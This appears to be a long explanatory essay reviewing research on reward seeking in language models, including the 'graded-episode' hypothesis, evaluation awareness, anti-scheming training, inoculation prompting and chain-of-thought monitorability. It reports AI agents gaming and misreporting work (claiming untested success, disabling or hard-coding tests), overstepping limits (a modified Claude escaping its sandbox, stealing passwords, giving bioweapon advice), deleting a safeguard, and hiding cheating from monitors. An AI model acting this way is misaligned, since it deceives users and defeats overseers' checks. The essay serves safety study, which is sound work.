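The blogger distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that RL can produce in a model. A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation. Flexible pursuit aims at a result, so it changes when the model learns that something else would work better.

Claude Fable 5's verbal habits are an example of reflexes. Many people suspect that the model learned its stock phrases from a language-model judge that rewarded them too easily. A user can convince Fable that one of these phrases doesn't work on them, and Fable will accurately explain why. It will then use the phrase again, which a model trying to please that user would not do.

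The blogger also imagines training environments that share a security hole, which the same command always exploits. A model might learn to type that command at the start of every session, even on computers where it does nothing. That habit alone would be annoying, but it wouldn't let the model break into a company's systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their goal flexibly, changing their approach as earlier attempts failed.

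In the sorting example, the shortcut model's behavior is a reflex, while the reward-seeking model's is flexible pursuit. The blogger thinks nearly all the faults people meet in everyday use are reflexes. But the boundary may not be sharp. One reader pointed out that more varied training could make reflexes respond to more features of a situation, until they are hard to tell apart from flexible pursuit.

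### The graded-episode hypothesis

The blogger's proposed solution is that one model can have both, and that it starts to pursue scores flexibly when the situation looks like a graded episode, meaning a task that will end in a score. Typical signs would be a self-contained job, an automatic check and no human to talk to.

The blogger compares this to moving from school to work. People who learned exam technique at school keep what they learned when they get a job, but they don't try to work out a marking scheme that their manager doesn't have. The technique comes back if they sit another exam. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's programming skill carries over from training to open-ended discussion, but most of its score-chasing doesn't. The blogger finds this remarkable because RL rewarded both.

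The hypothesis concerns tasks that look graded, which aren't the same as tests. People who write safety tests try to disguise them, and can change the disguise when models learn to recognise it. But people who write training tasks usually want the model to know what counts as success, so these tasks may continue to look graded, as school exams and job interviews do.

The blogger doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true, but offers an informal comparison. Sometimes the blogger had a rough measure of quality and ran a loop in which a model, usually a recent Claude, submitted work, saw its score and tried again. The models became fixated on the score and found solutions that scored well but missed the point. In some cases, the score came from a language model using written criteria. The blogger then removed the score and gave the criteria to the model doing the work as guidance.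 The fixation disappeared, and the new solutions were much closer to what the blogger wanted, though perhaps slightly worse by the original measure.

This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis in the blogger's argument, because the task stayed the same. But the blogger didn't study it systematically, and the score wasn't the only thing that changed. The second prompt also told the model to use its own judgement, so a model that was simply following instructions would have behaved differently too.

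### What other people see in real use

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has had a much worse experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he describes models that stop early, claim to have finished, play down problems and cheat without saying so. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over 50% of the time on some kinds of task, though he isn't sure how far this applies elsewhere. He warns that his use is unusual, since he often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on very hard tasks.

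One of his examples fits the graded-episode hypothesis well. Several agents were working separately to raise a number, and one got a much better result by cheating blatantly. Another model, asked to merge their approaches, didn't clearly flag the cheating, but as soon as Greenblatt asked, it admitted that it had known. However, he found cheating much more common when a task was very hard and no program could grade it cleanly. If an obvious automatic score were the main trigger, we would expect more cheating on tasks that a program can grade cleanly.

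Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks much of it comes from a patchwork of motives that did well in training, rather than one clear aim. The blogger classes these faults as reflexes because they persist when users object, but some look more flexible than reflexes. To stop an agent from quitting early, Greenblatt made it complete a checklist and then print a statement that it had done so. The agent sometimes printed the statement without completing the checklist, and it found new excuses as he ruled out old ones. The agent could still have a strong habit of stopping early and be making up excuses to fit.

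*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, reports how common such behaviour was in about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. Transluce used a language model to look for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means giving the user a falsely good impression of the work, for example by saying that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the work without permission, for example by disabling a test. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and Transluce used a second model to challenge each severe verdict.

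| Sessions | Behaviour | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Mild misbehaviour is therefore fairly common in ordinary work, at least in the public dataset. The large gap between the two datasets suggests that circumstances matter, but their users, tasks and models may all have differed. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules to break. Many other sessions had no check to evade. Some users may also have been happy for the agent to skip a step.

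The agents' reasoning was mostly about getting the job done. Before disabling a check, they often called it "pragmatic" or "expedient", especially when the change was small. In one session, a safeguard stopped an agent from editing code it was supposed to delegate, so the agent deleted the safeguard's trigger. This is closer to impatience than to working out what a grader rewards. Transluce didn't sort the sessions by how much they resembled graded tasks, so its rates can't confirm or refute the hypothesis. The raw data is public, so somebody could compare sessions that have a stated target and automatic feedback with those that are mainly conversation.

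### What else differs between tests and everyday work

A researcher on OpenAI's metagaming study thought the blogger relied too heavily on personal experience, and expected most people to agree that models hack fairly regularly in everyday coding. Nobody claimed that models always hack, the researcher argued, so it was no mystery that they often don't. The researcher also cited experiments by Højmark and colleagues as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

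The blogger had already accepted those experiments, and replied that models could hack regularly in some everyday settings even if their behaviour depends on context. The researcher called this a weaker and more reasonable claim than the original post seemed to make. By the end, they disagreed more about how much models misbehave in ordinary use than about whether context matters.

They also disagreed about why the model is good at software design. The blogger thought the skill had spread from training on checkable tasks. The researcher thought companies probably train for it directly, using language models to grade designs against written criteria. Another reader went further, suggesting that much of a coding agent's helpfulness comes from RL with realistic prompts and complicated graders. When a model can't easily guess the criteria, the best way to score well may be to do what the user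 wants. If so, a model could behave well in conversation while its drive to win evaluations is still active.

Task length is another possible explanation. Most training and test tasks run for long stretches without a human, while in most everyday work people correct the model frequently. One programmer described giving an agent a few hundred tests and telling it to keep going until they all passed. Hours later, the agent reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hard-coded the answers to 10 others. That task was long and unsupervised, but it also had an obvious target, so it fits both explanations.

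A task's difficulty matters too. A user who spent hours with Claude Sonnet 5 on a damaged Windows disk said the model seemed increasingly desperate and behaved worse as the session went on, even though the task wasn't scored. Benchmarks contain many more tasks that a model can't complete honestly than ordinary work does.

### Whether models can tell tests from real use

The graded-episode hypothesis depends on models being able to tell graded tasks from ungraded ones. Researchers have measured a related ability, telling tests from real use. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

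In 2025, Needham and colleagues made an early benchmark of whether models can tell tests from real conversations, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports their results for nine frontier models, with AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. In its own experiments on 13 benchmarks, 12 newer judge models scored above 0.75. The two studies used different transcripts, so the figures don't show whether models have become better or worse at this. *EvalDetectBench* also corrects for which model produced each transcript, because if the tests and the real conversations came from different models, a judge could tell them apart by writing style.

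A model may also represent the difference between tests and real use without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) on six models. In every model, the best probe separated test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

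These studies show only that models could behave differently in tests. *EvalDetectBench* distinguishes being able to do this from actually doing it, and measures only the ability. The studies also measured whether models can recognize tests, not whether they can recognize graded tasks. An agent working on a user's real project with an automatic score is not being tested, but its work looks graded. A model could therefore be excellent at spotting tests and still chase the user's score.

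### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes an experiment that tested whether recognising an evaluation affects a model's covert misbehaviour. The model misbehaved more when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, and less when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. Neither change had a complete effect, perhaps because a model can still suspect a test after the written evidence is gone.

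Hobbhahn also describes experiments in which Anthropic found features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to fake or suspicious content and steered the model away from them. When steered away from some of these features, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn thinks this fits a model that acts on its awareness of tests, though he says questions about cause and effect remain. Steering away from an idea like "suspicious content" could also make a model less careful.

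*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model deliberately trained to produce a marker that depends on whether it is being tested. The marker became more common when the prompt stated that the situation was an evaluation, and almost disappeared when the prompt stated that it wasn't. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a model in deployment. A vague statement that a task is "real" may therefore not be enough to stop a model from treating it as a test. Because the researchers built the link between recognition and behaviour into this model, the result is little evidence of how often such a link arises naturally.

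*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed evaluation awareness in two models to see whether they had been hiding a bias towards their own survival, but the bias didn't increase in either. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a low bias score of 12.7% and showed signs of evaluation awareness in 42.6% of cases. The researchers couldn't steer that model to suppress its awareness, so they couldn't tell whether it was unbiased or behaving well because it recognised the test. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* notes that the late o3 checkpoint often correctly identified alignment tests and still chose the misaligned action.

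In the experiments where suspecting a test affected misbehaviour, it made models behave better. Under the graded-episode hypothesis, models behave worse when they expect a score. Both can be true, because a safety test seems to reward restraint, while a hard programming benchmark seems to reward a pass by any method. A single drive to satisfy the grader would produce both patterns, but so would two separate habits, such as being careful in moral dilemmas and persistent on puzzles.

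### A model that Anthropic let cheat

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model can be ruthless in graded tasks and well behaved elsewhere. The researchers created Hacker-Opus by giving a large Claude model extensive RL on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew it could hack.

In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its isolated environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it did this after describing the target as real, so its behaviour didn't depend on believing that nobody would be harmed. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. In its chain of thought, it expressed a strong desire for a high score. The checkpoint it was trained from never made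 an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that lacked a clear grader or a harmful option that would earn high reward, and Qi and colleagues found no signs of self-preservation or research sabotage. This pattern closely matches the graded-episode hypothesis, and it is hard to explain with a few reflexes because the attacks took many steps. But while some of the tests Hacker-Opus passed may have lacked a visible grader, others may have offered nothing to gain by misbehaving, and even a model that always pursues reward could have passed those.

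*RL creates split personas* proposes a different explanation of the same pattern. When RL rewards a hack, the model learns both that hacking is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in similar situations. Training on other tasks cancels most of the general lesson but only part of the specific one. The model ends up with different characters for different situations, each with its own values and beliefs, and doesn't necessarily have one character that works out what every grader rewards.

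One of those beliefs could be about whether the situation is real. The post cites an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its internet connection was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for the security of its connections. If hacks earn reward only when the model goes ahead with them, RL may favour whatever beliefs let it do so. The post predicts that a model could correctly identify an environment as real when asked, but call it a simulation when it has a task to finish. A high score on a test of recognising real environments would then be a poor guide to what the model believes while working.

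This account predicts context-dependent behaviour without a drive to win. But as the post acknowledges, the account doesn't readily explain why models reason more about graders as RL goes on. The post suggests that models may use "the grader would want this" as a convenient excuse for whatever earns reward, but puts the chance that this explains the behaviour at only about 30%.

### What a context-dependent drive would mean

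A model that chases scores only when a task looks graded could still have a general drive to win evaluations, as long as it does so in essays and customer service as well as in programming. If it didn't chase scores in an unscored conversation, that wouldn't be evidence against such a drive.

Such a drive could still do harm even if it stayed inactive in ordinary use, because users can recreate the conditions that trigger it. People increasingly give agents a target and let them work in a loop until they reach it. *Chasing the Public Score* studied users who supervise an agent mainly by asking for a better score on a file whose correct answers are in the agent's workspace. In a preliminary task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited those answers within 10 rounds. The user asked for a higher number, so the models may have taken the request too literally. But a company that manages an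 agent by sales figures or closed support tickets gives it much the same incentive.

Monitoring might also lead a model to treat an ordinary job as graded. OpenAI counts a monitor that checks a deployed model's work as a kind of grader. A model that knows it is being monitored could either behave well or look for ways to satisfy the monitor, even if the visible score is removed.

### An experiment that separates the score from the loophole

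Everyday conversations usually lack both a score and an easy way to cheat, while the tests in which models cheat most tend to have both. An experiment could separate the effects of the two by giving a model the same tasks in four versions, with or without a visible score and with or without an easy way to cheat.

Suppose each task is to write a program that sorts customer complaints into categories. In every version, the user asks for a program that will work on new complaints, so copying known answers clearly breaks the request. In the scored versions, the model sees a number after each attempt, while in the others the user describes the same mistakes in words, so the feedback is equally useful. The versions with a loophole include a readable file of correct answers, and in the rest that file contains nothing useful. Researchers then measure how well each program sorts a hidden set of new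 complaints.

The researchers would count every attempt to get the result by cheating, including attempts that failed. With invented numbers, four explanations might give these rates:

| What drives the model | Score and loophole | Loophole only | Score only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reflex, such as always searching for an answers file | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Taking any easy shortcut it notices | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
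| Pursuit triggered by a visible score | 40% | 2% | 25% | 1% |
| Pursuit of an imagined grader on every task | 40% | 35% | 25% | 20% |

The versions without a loophole help distinguish a model that is pursuing a score, which should still look for a weakness, from one that only takes easy shortcuts. If a visible score makes the program worse on the new, hidden complaints even when the model can't cheat, the model has fixated on the number, as the blogger described.

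A model could also respond to the score by reflex, if it had learned to open an answers file whenever it saw a number. To rule this out, the researchers would use several unfamiliar loopholes and change the grader halfway through. For example, they could tell the model that the score now depends on a written explanation instead of the answers. A model acting by reflex would keep doing what it did before, while one flexibly pursuing the score would switch to working on the explanation.

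All four versions should last equally long, include the same number of messages from a person and cover a range of difficulty, since each of these could affect cheating. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 2% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 370 independent attempts at each version. They should then repeat the experiment with essays and customer conversations to see whether the drive is general.

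Hacker-Opus and the checkpoint it started from would be good first subjects. If the visible score made a much larger difference to Hacker-Opus than to the earlier checkpoint, the RL would be the likely cause. Adding a model that had the same amount of RL on sound graders would show whether the effect depends on rewarding cheating.

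## What later training removes, hides or prevents

The safety training that companies give a model before release might remove a drive to win evaluations, but this is hard to check because that training also uses graders. Suppose one model values honesty and another has learned that safety graders reward honesty. Both answer honestly whenever a grader is checking and earn full reward, so further training of this kind cannot distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may therefore change only what a model believes about its graders.

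Developers usually try to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by training it on more varied tasks, including some where pursuing that goal earns a low score. This would have helped the agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin. It may not help with a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what each new grader will reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. The model might learn that graders check for honesty on some kinds of task, and behave as before on the others.

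### Training models not to scheme

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train deception out of two released models, o3 and o4-mini (Hobbhahn 2025, in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*). They targeted covert action, which includes lying, hiding an action and deliberately leaving out important information.

The researchers used a method called deliberative alignment. They wrote at most a page of principles, such as never to deceive anyone, and collected attempts at training tasks with the principles in the prompt. They kept the attempts that were honest and gave the principles as the reason. They then trained the model to imitate those attempts without the principles in the prompt, so that it would learn the principles. Finally, they used RL that rewarded honest actions and ignored the reasoning.

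In the training tasks, the model could finish its work only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and report the problem. The researchers added very similar tasks that had an honest solution, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They then tested it in 26 different environments covering sabotage, sandbagging, reward hacking and other kinds of deception. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. These figures include only cases where people who read the model's reasoning found clear intent to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double them.

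The models also became more likely to write that they were being tested, with the rate in o3 rising from about 2% to about 5%. The researchers showed that such thoughts can affect behaviour by editing chains of thought. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24% when they removed the thoughts, and fell from 24% to 18% when they inserted them.

Some of the improvement therefore probably came from recognising tests, though Hobbhahn doubts that all of it did, and the results for o3 support his doubt. Its stated awareness of being tested rose by about 3 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those extra cases, stated awareness would explain less than a quarter of the fall. Awareness that the model didn't write down could explain more.

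Two further tests suggest that the training did more than teach the models to spot tests. In one, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5. After the anti-scheming training, it attempted sabotage much less often, and when it did, it tended to say so openly, sometimes even emailing people about it. The researchers still found situations where it sabotaged GPT-5 in secret.

In the other test, the trained model went through coding RL that used over 100 times the computation of the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%. But it cited the principles in 65.8% of cases, down from 81.5%, and increasingly reasoned that finishing the task mattered more.

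Anti-scheming training may work less well on models that already think a lot about graders. Højmark and colleagues report that it generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Hobbhahn worries that RL could then produce what he calls "a reward hacker for alignment" by reinforcing thoughts like "I'm being trained not to scheme, so I should answer like this".

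### Penalties that teach models to hide

Developers could instead penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. But OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that such penalties can leave the cheating in place and obscure the reasoning behind it, as Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) note in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. This is probably because a model that cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning avoids the penalty and still earns the reward, which depends on its answer.

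For this reason, the anti-scheming team ignored the models' reasoning during RL. But at the earlier stage it had selected attempts partly by their reasoning, which put some pressure on what the models wrote.

Penalising the answers can cause similar problems. Wong and colleagues trained a small model on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests, and penalised it when a second model flagged an answer as a hack. In most runs, the trained model still learned to hack. It also learned to make its hacks look legitimate, and the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

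Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as the real ones, even when the simulated monitors were less accurate before training. Random mistakes have no pattern that a model can learn to exploit. A monitor's accuracy before training therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work once a model is learning to get past it.

In the study where models copied one another's hacks, Hu and colleagues also trained four models with RL under instructions that ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it, and the models often disguised it in their reasoning. One model could still correctly identify the hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

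A faulty reward may be enough to make a model's reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained on flawed rewards hacked at least 59% of the time on coding tasks, and that monitors reading their reasoning mostly failed to detect the hacking. The reasoning either described following the instructions or shrank to short, uninformative phrases. So the motive may not have changed when a model writes about graders less often, as happened on one of the o3 tests after safety training.

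### Permitting the hack during training

Inoculation prompting, which largely prevented misalignment in Anthropic's production experiment, takes the opposite approach and permits the cheating. With RL, it works as follows:

1. Developers add a line to the training prompt, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case."
2. The model attempts the task with that line in view, and some attempts cheat.
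3. The grader rewards the cheating, so the model learns to cheat when the prompt permits it. Because it had permission, it doesn't learn that it is the kind of model that cheats against people's wishes.
4. Developers remove the line before they release the model.

Inoculation prompting adds a line to the training prompts that asks the model to cheat. The line is meant to make the model cheat less once it is removed, and to stop cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the first effect by training a small model to imitate programs that passed the visible test but failed others. When the training prompts had asked for such programs, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than it did without inoculation. Two of the four wordings even made the model better than it was before training, although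 every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions worked much worse.

The method can be sensitive to wording. In a maths experiment, Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation with RL on their number puzzle. Two models cheated in nearly every attempt while the added line was present and almost never after it was removed.

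Results on the second effect are mixed. Inoculation prevented misalignment in Jose and Stastny's experiment, but the UK AI Security Institute's team found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. The line also has to be present during the hacking RL. Jose and Stastny's documents in favour of hacking did not work as a substitute, and models given them became more misaligned than models without them.

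An inoculated model still learns the hack, and training under a permissive prompt may even make it learn the hack faster. It could start hacking again if a later prompt resembles the permission. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, reports that models inoculated against writing insecure code behaved well by default but badly when told "You are evil". They also behaved badly to some degree when told only that they write insecure code.

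In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could also make models misbehave, even when the prompts meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when a model learned from its own answers, as it does in RL. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact training prompt 11.6% of the time when it had learned from its own answers, and 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. Prompts that only resembled the training prompt did not bring out misaligned answers in the version trained on its own answers.

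Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary safety training can leave the same kind of trigger. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but about ten times as many when the prompt looked like a coding task. The higher rate was only 0.41%, so the later training had removed most of the problem.

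Benchmarks could be an important trigger for hacking in an inoculated model, because a prompt to get the highest possible score may look much more like permission to cheat than an ordinary user's request does. The model could then hack in tests and behave well elsewhere. The graded-episode hypothesis predicts the same pattern for a different reason.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already used inoculation in risky parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes try to make the permission harder to reproduce by replacing the English sentence with an invented token that users can't type. In one experiment, they trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the English instruction, 32% of the model's answers were misaligned after ordinary inoculation,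 compared with 0.1% after inoculation with the invented token. But the behaviour was still in the model. On two of the three models they tested, an attacker with access to the weights could bring some of it back.

Another related method keeps the model's attention on the grader and tries to use it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes adding labels to the training data showing how an answer will be evaluated. The aim is to teach the model how behaviour should change under stronger oversight. The method has had only two small trials so far.

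Inoculation may slow the growth of reward-seeking because the model never has to ignore what people want to earn reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* predicts that inoculation can't stop this growth entirely. It could speed up the growth on tasks where the prompt draws the model's attention to a conflict between reward and what people want that it hadn't noticed. Nobody has yet tested these predictions by measuring the grader gap with and without inoculation.

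### Repairing the graders

Closing a grader's loopholes before training removes the reward for cheating, so the model doesn't need to be given permission to cheat. Jose and Stastny trained some models on a version of their programming tasks with the loopholes closed, and those models didn't become more misaligned. In Wong and colleagues' programming experiment, models trained without the loophole learned to solve far more problems than models trained with the loophole and a realistic monitor.

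Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems reduced hacking, with or without a monitor. This makes sense if the model learns whichever approach earns more reward, since honest work is rewarded more often on problems the model can solve. Developers can also reward a model for reporting that it can't finish a task by honest means. The anti-scheming team did this, but ExploitGym didn't.

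Before training, the anti-scheming team checked its tasks with two agents, one told to be scrupulously honest and the other to lie and cheat whenever it could. A task needed fixing if the honest agent couldn't earn full reward or the dishonest one could.

Fixes made after a model has learned to seek reward may come too late, because a reward-seeking model also does honest work when the grader is sound. *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* argues that training which produces reward hacking is also more likely to produce training-gaming, in which a model performs well in training to serve its own goals. Adding an honesty grader may work less well than fixing the faulty grader. Hobbhahn argues that if cheating is still the best way to pass, the model will learn to cheat in ways the honesty grader can't detect.

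### Rewarding good behaviour

Training that rewards cheating can make a model behave worse in general, so rewarding good behaviour might have the opposite effect. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a realistic RL mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

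The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, 30 of them by a statistically significant margin, and significantly worse on three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. A stricter version of the experiment used only conversations about health for the 5%. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the comparison model.

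Health advice has little in common with programming tests, so separate habits don't explain this result well. The result contrasts with the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, in which rewarding good behaviour in conversation did not reduce hacking on programming tests. RL was rewarding the hacks at the same time in that experiment, and this incentive may have been too strong for the conversational training to overcome.

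The result doesn't prove that the model's motives improved. A reward-seeking model could learn from the health conversations that graders reward honesty and then apply that belief to code. All the evaluations on which the model improved also had graders, so they don't rule this out.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that, after training on bad medical advice, the model kept much more of its good behaviour on non-health topics than a comparison model did. But the comparison model had received no RL, so ordinary RL might have given some of the same protection.

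### Mallen's warning about removing the visible cases

Mallen worries about what happens if developers keep training until they no longer see any reward-seeking. Developers can test a model by honestly offering it high reward for doing something harmful. This can catch a model that wants reward on its current task, but not one that wants influence after its release. If developers train against every model that accepts the offer, they may end up with one that behaves well or one that is better at avoiding detection.

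*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a ratchet in which developers catch and penalise some of an AI's misbehaviour, and each round leaves an AI that is more patient or harder to detect. This could leave developers worse off if it turns a fitness-seeker into a classic schemer, which Mallen, in Redwood Research's analysis of fitness-seeking, considers less safe in many ways.

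Discarding models that a test identifies as reward-seekers can raise the share of hidden reward-seekers among those that remain, even as it raises the share with good motives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 training runs produce 20 models with good motives, 70 visible reward-seekers and 10 hidden ones, and that a test catches 63 of the visible ones and none of the others. If developers discard those 63, 37 models remain. The share with good motives rises from 20% to 54%, and the hidden share rises from 10% to 27%.

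Suppose instead that they retrain the 63, which gives 42 of them good motives and teaches the other 21 to hide their reward-seeking. Of the 100 models, 62 now have good motives and 31 are hidden reward-seekers. Developers are more likely to get a good model than before, but also three times as likely to get one that their tests can't catch. Nobody has measured how often retraining has each effect, so the warning is plausible but has no direct evidence behind it.

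Mallen thinks developers could avoid much of the danger by keeping some good tests out of training, but competition may discourage them from doing so. If a model keeps failing those tests, a company has to release it anyway, train against the warning signs or fall behind its rivals. These tests can also become less useful if a model learns a general habit of avoiding notice, so developers also need to understand why a change in training improved the test results.

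### Evidence that would separate the two views

On a more optimistic view, production training removes much of the tendency by teaching models to value good behaviour itself. This view fits the findings that covert actions fell across 26 varied environments, that later coding RL did limited damage, and that good behaviour spread from health to code. It also fits the case of the model that began to announce its sabotage openly, since a model that had only become better at hiding would have concealed it. But a model that had learned a broad rule such as "graders reward honesty" could also produce most of these results.

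A better test would change the model's beliefs after its safety training. Researchers could apply Højmark and colleagues' method to the released o3, then give it the promise test again. The first row of the table below is the late checkpoint's actual result, and the other rows use invented numbers to show what each view predicts.

| Model | Breaks promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise when the grader rewards honesty |
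|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoint, before safety training | 87% | 9% |
| Released model, if safety training changed its values | 4% | 2% |
| Released model, if it changed only beliefs about graders | 75% | 3% |

Training on documents can itself undo some safety training. To check for this, the researchers would need to train another copy of the released model on the same amount of unrelated text. If that copy also started breaking promises, a large gap in the main experiment might come from the loss of safety training.

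Researchers could also give identical safety training to an early and a late checkpoint from the same RL run. If reward-seeking makes safety training shallower, the late checkpoint should keep a larger grader gap and improve less on tasks unlike those in the safety training. OpenAI could make a similar comparison with its health-trained model. If rewarding good health advice weakened the model's tendency to aim for what graders reward, its grader gap on code should be smaller than the comparison model's, even for something as trivial as quotation marks.
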